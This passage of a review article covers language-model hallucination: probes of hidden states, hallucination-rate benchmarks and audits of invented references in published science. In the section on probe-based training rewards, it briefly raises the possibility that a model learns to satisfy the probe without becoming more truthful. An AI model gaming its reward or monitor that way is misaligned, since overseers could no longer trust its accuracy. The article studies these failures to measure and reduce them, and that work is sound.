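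The network also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets it hadn't trained on, and the method gave similar gains on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but all of the tests concern whether a question is answerable. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions, and most of the errors that worry scientists are of that kind. For example, a question about a birthday printed in only one obituary has a correct answer that the model hasn't learned.

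### Ignorance or a hard question?

For answerable questions, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state (the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer) and predicts whether the answer will be right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, confirmed that hidden states contain information about the truth of an answer. But their probes worked on new material only when it required a similar skill, which suggests that there is no single, universal sign of truth. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a probe did worse when the questions differed from those it had trained on, so a probe trained on trivia could easily fail on questions about enzymes. Servedio et al. (2025) add that much of the earlier evidence came from artificial true and false statements rather than text that the models wrote.

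A probe can also succeed by relying on features of the question rather than on what the model knows. For example, questions about obscure people are usually harder, and this is clear from the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question and basic facts about it, such as its subject. The 784 questions included obscure facts that were probably in the models' training data and events too recent to be in it. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers at most 3 points better than the question-only classifiers, which is within the noise, and it did slightly worse than them on the obscure questions.

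This model also declined for the wrong reason. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. It never declined an obscure question, though it got two thirds of them wrong. A scientist who saw it decline questions about 2025 might trust its answer about an obscure film from 1968, which would be confident but usually wrong.

Another way to separate difficulty from ignorance is to give the probe a different model's hidden state. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes that read another model's state generally predicted a model's errors about as well as probes that read its own. The models agreed on which factual questions they got right or wrong about 80% of the time, so difficulty for one model is a decent sign of difficulty for another. On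 factual questions where two models differed, reading a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5%, but it gave none in mathematics.

A signal of how hard a question is can still be useful, because a model could use it to abstain on hard questions without any private knowledge of itself. The signal fails where the model's knowledge is uneven, for example when it has learned one obscure chemist's career but not another's.

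Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add once software has used everything visible from outside the model, such as token probabilities and variation between samples. Their tests covered cybersecurity, where models invent catalogue numbers for software weaknesses much as they invent references. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 when models had to recall these numbers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, since one model's errors could already be detected almost perfectly from the catalogue number alone. These results weaken the case for probes, but they don't support Ackermann and Emanuilov, because training could still use a sign of error that appears in a model's probabilities.

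The case that models hold more knowledge than their outputs show has weakened over the past year. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported that reading hidden states picked correct answers far more often than the models' output probabilities did, by up to 32 points on factual questions. The comparison favoured the hidden states because the three smallest models, judged by their output probabilities, chose correctly only 35–44% of the time on one test, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers later retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, in effect retreating from the original claim.

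Statistics may be an exception. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a simple formula fitted to a model's hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Fitting the formula usually took a few dozen known values, so a scientist could do the same with an open model. The formula can improve the estimate, but it doesn't flag when the written answer is wrong.

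*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) provides the strongest support for Ackermann and Emanuilov. It separates errors based on real associations from errors unrelated to the subject of the question. When a model draws on something it has learned about a person and still gives a wrong answer, its internal processing resembles correct recall, and existing detectors struggle to tell the two apart. The paper wrongly credited to Karpathy looks like such an error, since he does work in that field. The premise that no sign of ignorance exists is therefore too strong, but it may be nearly right for the most plausible mistakes, which a tired reader is also most likely to miss.

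### From a sign to a habit

Detecting ignorance doesn't by itself make a model abstain. When Kazei pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B in the direction associated with refusal, most invented answers began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. The rest went back to giving an answer.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether training can use this internal signal. It used probes of a model's internal features to reward the model for retracting or correcting its own hallucinations. The trained model hallucinated 58% less when software generated 32 candidates and kept the best. However, the original model did about as well when monitoring software flagged errors and intervened while it wrote. The experiment therefore shows that the signal is useful, but not that training has made the external monitor unnecessary. A model rewarded by a probe might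 also learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful, so somebody has to check its answers against other evidence.

Kazei's results offer weak evidence that post-training can strengthen the sign. Llama 3.2 3B was the exception among the small models. On two tests of factual knowledge, a probe of its hidden states predicted whether it would answer correctly 21 to 25 points better than the question alone did, and the probe kept most of that advantage on questions from a different test. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar. That training may explain the difference, but Llama differs from the other models in many other ways, and nobody has retrained it without that stage.

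### Larger models and a decisive test

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones scientists use. Outsiders can resample answers from a commercial chatbot, but they usually can't read its hidden states, so only the developers can run probes on the largest models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. This could mean either that the newer model has learned more facts or that it responds better to signs that it lacks them.

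A decisive test would ask a frontier model research questions that are answerable but obscure enough that it gets many wrong. Researchers would train a probe to predict these errors from the model's hidden state, using questions from some fields, such as chemistry and history, and then test it on another, such as ecology. The predictions would count as a sign of the model's own ignorance only if they were more accurate than predictions from the question's wording and from a second model's hidden state. They would then train two copies of the model to abstain, guiding one with the probe and the other with a scrambled version of it, and have ecologists check the answers.

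If the copy with the working probe made far fewer false statements about ecology while giving as many right answers, most of its earlier hallucinations on the subject would have been failures to act on an available sign. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because a better probe might still find what the first one missed. The strongest evidence for the inherent view would be errors that several kinds of probe failed to detect and that looked just like correct recall at every layer. Developers could then reduce those errors only by teaching the model more facts or by checking its answers from outside.

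## How often current models hallucinate

How often current models hallucinate depends on what a test counts. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions on a hard test of factual memory. Rates are lower when models summarise a document. For three models on a 2026 leaderboard, 3% to 7% of summaries contained something the document didn't support. Rates are much higher for long answers with citations. In a February 2026 test, about 30% of the claims from the best system failed a check against sources, even though it could search the web.

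### What the "hallucination rate" counts

The broadest comparison of the newest models is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company asks each model hard questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and programming, and the model answers from memory. The original version had 6,000 questions, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy.

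Artificial Analysis publishes three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer costs nothing. The third result is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

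GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%. It therefore answered 37% of all the questions wrongly, which matches the net score of 20 (57 − 37) that Artificial Analysis published. GPT-5.5 thus gave 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website Live in the Future reported 1.51 because it mistakenly divided 86 by 57.

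The same arithmetic gives the share of wrong answers for other models. These are rounded percentages of all questions, except in the last column:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
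| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

The last row comes from the revised test, on which most models score lower, so it probably understates Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1. The Fable results also include some answers from older models, because Anthropic's software sends them the requests that trigger its safety filters. This happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

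Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it has more factual knowledge. It still gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. New models have not become steadily more cautious. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, leaving its net score level with Fable 5's. The technology site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

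OpenAI's newest models are similar. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra, so Astra's accuracy must be below 79% and it must have answered at least 12% of the questions wrongly.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the price of silence

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate in the table, which Artificial Analysis lists as 4% at the medium setting for how much the model reasons before answering. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that the model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss adds that the model answered at least 45% correctly, so it got no more than about 2.3% of all questions wrong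 (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

That is even better than the headline figure, but if the model's accuracy was close to 45%, it declined or only partly answered more than half of the questions.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate alone isn't impressive. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. Models this small can store few facts. Gemini 4 Carbon is impressive because it combines a low rate with many right answers. Excluding partial answers, at least 95% of its answers were right, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2.

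This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a model has no sign of its own ignorance. Without some such sign, Gemini 4 Carbon could not have declined so many of the questions it would have got wrong, though the sign may have reflected how hard a question was rather than whether the model lacked the relevant fact.

The better choice for a scientist between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67, the highest of any model. If it loses nine, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24. A chemist who wants ideas to test in the laboratory would do better with Fable 5.2. Someone filling in a table of melting points that nobody will recheck would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon, which leaves more answers blank, though looking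 the values up would be better still.

### Long answers with citations

Scientists often ask for several paragraphs with references, then ask more questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in similar conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers are obscure, with between 5 and 30 citations, and half are famous, with more than 1,000.

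The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A second model reads the reply and asks a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three replies. Software then extracts the claims, samples up to five from each reply, and searches for the cited sources, reading web pages and PDFs in full where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. For coding, the software marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

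In one example the researchers give, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

These are the rounded percentages hallucinated for some of the models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the lowest average of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download):

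| Model | Average | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54 | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38 | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 76 | 56 | 90 | 89 | 68 |

Search helped a lot overall, but in the table GPT-5.2 did worse with it on legal cases, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. Neither result is good evidence that search does harm, because gaps of two or three points could easily be chance when each legal figure rests on at most 1,500 claims and each coding figure on 600 replies.

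Search helped models find real sources more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's share of claims with faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They also observe that GPT cited more research papers, the kind of source a scientist would want, while Claude cited more encyclopaedias. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two models.

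The test is strict enough to reject some true claims. A model may give a correct fact but cite the wrong paper for it, which is a serious fault in a literature review but minor in casual conversation. The checking software is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking around 120 claims. The software's judgements about content matched theirs 87.9% of the time, while the students' judgements matched each other's 92.5% of the time.

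Models hallucinated more in longer conversations when the task required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later, so a scientist who notices an invented reference should probably start a new conversation. In coding, errors became less common as the conversation went on, because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing a particular function.

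More reasoning reduced hallucination in some models but not others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, though the medium setting was worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. This fits the pathway that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name switches off the tendency to decline. An obscure paper may appear in the training text just often enough to trigger an answer.

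### One model, very different rates

GPT-5's results vary widely with the type of test. Without web search, its hallucination rate was around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers, according to Fan and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with the GPT-5 models. On HalluHard, also without search, the rate was 71.8%. In Kalai and colleagues' run of SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly from memory.

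LongFact's questions are about subjects that many web pages cover, and the model can choose the facts it is most likely to get right. Each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact, often an obscure one. HalluHard lets the model choose its facts but requires a source for each, and the source is much harder to recall correctly than the fact itself. We would expect this from the singleton argument, since many people may repeat a paper's main finding while the details appear only in the paper.

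Even if only 1% of claims are false, many answers with 100 claims will contain at least one, so readers need to know whether a published hallucination rate refers to claims or whole answers.

Summarizing a document requires much less recall, because the document supplies every fact and the model only has to avoid adding or changing any. The company Vectara has ranked models on this task since 2023. Its software judges whether each summary contains anything the document doesn't support, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do. Voss reports rates from July 2026 of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from the French company Mistral, and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported material or contradict the relevant text even when they are given it.

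A good memory doesn't guarantee good work with documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models on FACTS, a set of tests from Google. These are percentages, with higher scores better:

| Model | From memory | From a supplied document | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
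| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 46 points when both answer from memory, but by only 7 when both work from a document, where GPT-5 is slightly ahead of both. Document tests are therefore more useful to a scientist choosing a model to summarise papers, and search tests to one who plans to let the model search.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still leave out key facts. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of questions about software because it did so more often than its predecessor.

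### The trend since 2023 and the question of a floor

Models have clearly improved on tests that have results from several years. *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?* reports that even leading models answered fewer than 40% of SimpleQA's questions correctly when the test appeared in 2024. When Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 37% correctly. The test's creators chose questions that were difficult for models of the time, which kept the early scores low.

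SimpleQA is nearly useless for comparing leading models that can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1%, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

AA-Omniscience has a shorter history but shows faster progress. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones in late 2025. The best net score was 13 at that time, and it rose to 33 in spring 2026, 44 by the autumn and 67 in November. Models score almost the same on the questions Artificial Analysis has published as on those it keeps private, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models. This suggests that the gains did not come from learning the published questions.

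Hallucination rates for summaries are harder to interpret because Vectara replaced its original documents with a more varied set, so rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. Anyone who compares a low rate from 2024 with a higher one from 2026 may wrongly conclude that models have become worse. By the time of the change, the leading models had bunched together at the top of the old leaderboard, which suggests that simple summarising had become easy for them.

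These tests can't establish that hallucination has a minimum rate, though some people take the remaining errors as a sign that it does. When models do well on a test, its makers remove the easy questions or build a harder test, so error rates on the newest tests will be substantial however good the models become. Error rates on an old test can't fall to zero either, because its answer key contains mistakes and would mark some of a perfect model's correct answers wrong.

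The speed of recent progress also doesn't indicate where it might stop. Anthropic's best public model answered about 24% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly in September 2026 and about 12% in November. A model can reduce wrong answers further by declining more often, as Gemini 4 Carbon does, but it still can't correctly answer questions about rare facts it hasn't learned. Any lasting limit is therefore more likely to appear in the share of questions that a model either answers wrongly or declines. For the most accurate model on the test, that share was 43% in spring 2026 and 21% in November.

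That share will probably never reach zero for models working from memory. Fan and colleagues point out that new obscure facts keep appearing, and a model can't remember a paper published after its training ended. Scientists ask about new papers more than most people do, so they may see less improvement than these scores suggest.

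## Invented references in published science

Benchmarks measure how often models hallucinate in tests, but not how many of those errors scientists catch before they publish. Researchers can look for invented references in published papers by checking citations against public databases, which list most existing articles. No such database exists for the other claims in a paper, so invented references are the best-measured case of hallucination reaching the scientific record.

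### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers sampled a random tenth of the recent ones.

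Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large catalogues of scholarly works, allowing for small differences in spelling. It found 95.1% of the titles. The researchers checked the unmatched ones by hand and found that most either came from references to non-academic sources or had been extracted badly. They used a language model to remove the non-academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

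A reference that still matches nothing may be real, for instance an old thesis that no catalogue lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fake. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose. They treat the earlier share as the normal rate of mistakes and unlisted works, subtract it, and count only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of references had matched nothing in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, their estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%. These are their actual estimates for August 2025:

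| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because they looked only for titles that don't exist and ignored real titles with the wrong authors or journal. The Google Scholar step probably lowers the estimate too. A title counted as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that other authors had copied could pass as genuine.

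The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that chatbots began to search the web and assemble reference lists at that time. Their evidence that language models are responsible is a correlation. Fields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references (r = 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers.

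### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, began counting fake references after nearly publishing one himself. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. The chatbot added a reference that didn't exist, and Topaz missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed.

Topaz and four colleagues then audited nearly 2.5 million articles that PubMed Central had made available between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software checked each reference that had a PubMed number, which identifies one article in the US national index of biomedical research, to see whether the cited title matched the article with that number. If it didn't, and further filters didn't explain the mismatch, the software searched four databases for the title and classified the reference as fabricated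 if none of them had it. *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), published by Topaz's own school, Columbia Nursing, reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were fake and that they appeared in 2,810 papers.

According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and had reached one in 277 by early 2026. Review articles had 57% more fakes per paper than other articles, partly because their reference lists are longer. This matters because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews. In the worst example, a paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 checkable references were fake.

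Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fake references than Zhao and colleagues did in much the same library. Topaz and colleagues' rate at the end of 2025 was 51 fake references per 10,000 papers, or about one for every 195 papers. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.27% of references were fake, which is about one for every seven papers, at roughly 51 references per paper.

The Lancet figure is almost certainly too low. HealthDay (2026) reports that the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the method could catch a fake only if it carried another article's number or an invalid one. The team estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fake but, as Practical Neurology notes, they didn't estimate how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors have cited more real but unlisted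 works since 2022, because these would count as hallucinations. The true number is probably between the two. Both groups found a sharp rise starting in mid-2024, and that finding is more reliable than either total.

Topaz told 林 that the audit does not establish what caused the rise. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may have contributed. Two authors co-wrote 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fake references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so their involvement would not rule out chatbots as a cause.

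### When the counting software makes the errors

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure in November. A recheck of the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first audit had read the references from PDF files. A PDF stores where characters go on the page, so software that extracts the text often loses the spaces between words. Many references contain a DOI, a permanent identifier for an article. When the space after the DOI disappeared, the software treated the DOI and the web address that followed as one identifier. That identifier didn't lead to any article, so the software recorded the reference as a hallucination. Other supposed references seem to have been scraps of tables and captions.

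The first audit had flagged 939 references, none of which was fabricated. It extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and judged 326 doubtful ones individually. İlter had help from Claude, and no second person independently checked the verdicts.

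Zhao and colleagues guarded against this problem in several ways. They used LaTeX files for 61% of the arXiv papers, and structured records instead of PDFs for bioRxiv and SSRN. They searched by title, so mangled DOIs did not affect the results. They also subtracted the baseline, which is the most important safeguard because software that garbles the same share of references every year does not add to the excess.

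The subtraction fails if extraction errors become more common over time. A rise of only 0.2 percentage points since 2022 would account for half of the arXiv estimate. Software still read 39% of the arXiv papers from PDFs, and structured records also contain errors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the cited paper. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct but the publisher's database had recorded it wrongly.

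But faulty extraction is unlikely to explain most of the rise. It would have to worsen at about the same time in four collections that process references differently, and to worsen most in papers with signs of AI writing. Denny and colleagues also found an increase when they checked doubtful references by hand. At one annual conference on computing education, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one. The numbers are small, but they don't depend on an automatic count.

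### A few bad papers or many?

Zhao and colleagues argue that invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. İlter instead found invented references concentrated in a few papers. Two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fakes, and 46 contained none. If the fakes had been distributed at random, they would have appeared in around ten papers.

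The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The two worst papers in İlter's study had 7 fakes among 336 references and 4 among 194, about 2% in each, so Zhao and colleagues would have counted both as lightly affected. In The Lancet's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fakes, and those papers must contain between 63% and 82% of all the fakes found. Most papers have none, and a typical affected paper has a few among many real references. A reviewer who finds one fake therefore has good reason to check the rest of the list.

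İlter's rate is also less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% suggests, because the interval treats each reference as an independent draw, but invented references cluster within papers. Removing the two worst papers would lower the rate to about 0.02%, and adding two more like them would roughly double the original rate. Fifty papers are enough to discredit the 17% figure, but not to establish whether the rate on arXiv is nearer 0.1% or 0.4%.

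### References assembled from real parts

Nine of İlter's 13 fakes were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One of them is a distorted version of a real paper about moral judgements in language models:

| | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases | Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases… |
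| Authors | Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen | Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen, Rothkopf, Kersting |
| Journal | Patterns | Nature Machine Intelligence |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 |

The reference has the right first author, subject and year, but it gives two co-authors the wrong first names with the right surnames. Its DOI has the form that Patterns uses. One would expect this mix of correct and incorrect details from a model that has learned which words occur together around a paper without storing the paper's details exactly. İlter cautions that a person writing references from memory could make some of the same mistakes. That explanation is less likely for the papers with the most fake references, where the same invented co-authors appear in different references and one entry names its author as "The AI Guy".

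Chimeric references are hard for software to catch. A title search often returns the real paper as a near match, so the difference looks like a small typing error. Eight of the 13 fakes got through İlter's first automatic pass this way. Comparing author names helps only if the search finds the real paper, and it exposed just two of the nine chimeras. Looking up the identifier can make a fake more convincing. One reference gave the correct arXiv number for the well-known paper Self-Refine, but with an altered title and invented authors, so anyone who looked up the number would have found a real paper with a similar title.

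Automatic checks also flag references that authors did not invent. İlter's first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were fabricated. A journal that rejected papers on that evidence would have been wrong about nine in ten of the flagged references, and would still have missed most of the fabricated ones.

### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Papers with hallucinated references tend to have senior authors who have published less. Zhao and colleagues counted the papers each last author had produced by 2022 and compared the counts with those for papers from the same field and time. Those who cited hallucinated works had 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. A newcomer knows the literature less well and is less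 likely to notice that a plausible title is unfamiliar, and a lone author has no colleague who might notice it.

By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues think language models have let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many more papers. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because early-career researchers usually go on to publish more.

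Many invented references name people who don't seem to exist. Where Zhao and colleagues could link a name on arXiv to a real scientist, that scientist had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. Men's names were also more common by 6.4 percentage points, or 7.6% in relative terms, which implies about 91% of the names, compared with 84% in real references. The researchers describe the evidence on gender as suggestive.

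Invented references combine hallucination with bias. When a model lacks information about who wrote a paper, it still generates a name, and the most probable names are those that appear most often in text about the subject. Its errors therefore lean toward people who were already prominent, just as its answers about unfamiliar customs draw on the cultures most common in its training data. Marco Marelli and his co-authors predicted that language models would distort citations and further marginalize scientists who already received little attention. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this prediction, though they measured prominence and gender, not country or language.

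An invented reference does little for a famous scientist, because there is no article for it to count toward. Real references matter more, because there are hundreds of them for every fake. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with hallucinated references, the real references also favoured prominent authors, compared with papers from the same month and subfield with reference lists of the same length. Models may be steering scientists toward well-known work even when the references are real. But the comparison doesn't account for the citing scientists' experience, and newcomers might cite the famous names in their field without a chatbot's help.

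### What gets through, and what journals do about it

Preprint servers and journals stop only a minority of these references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that their rate of hallucinated references was more than four times that of accepted manuscripts. But they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv were in papers the moderators accepted. The moderators weren't looking for invented references and rejected these manuscripts mostly for other faults.

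Peer review also failed to remove most hallucinated references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Choosing a prestigious journal offers limited protection. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had clearly lower rates and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but the rest showed no consistent trend.

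Journals have begun to retract papers for invented references. *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that in July 2026 PNAS withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain by two researchers in Israel. They had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references did not exist. The commentary also included an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

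Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend using a model only to change the form of information that a scientist already has. Reformatting a reference list looks like such a task, but here it also required adding information, because a PubMed number doesn't contain an article's title or authors. An ordinary reference manager fetches these details from the database. Unless Copilot looked each number up, it had to generate them from what it had learned in training.

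Experienced editors, like newcomers, can publish invented references. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in the Journal of Further and Higher Education by the journal's two editors and deputy editor. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), the editorial cited articles that don't exist, and the editors' replies to the publisher didn't resolve the problem.

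Publishers rarely correct papers that contain invented references. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers and had acted on about 45. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a pharmacy paper that credits one of the site's founders with a nonexistent article in *Nature*. The paper came out in November 2025, and the reference was still there a year later.

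Delay in dealing with invented references matters because they spread. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it can't find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication, so a scientist who looks up an invented reference may find an entry that seems to confirm it exists.

Checking references before publication would keep invented ones out of published papers, and Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers check automatically before peer review. The Science family of journals already uses automated checks. 李 and 梅 cite its spokesperson as saying that the journals had not found an invented reference in any paper they had published.

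arXiv relies on punishment as well as detection. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain what it calls "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as a hallucinated reference or a leftover remark from the chatbot. CERN Courier (2026) reports that software picks out suspect papers and that readers can report others. arXiv normally holds all the co-authors responsible. After the year is up, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

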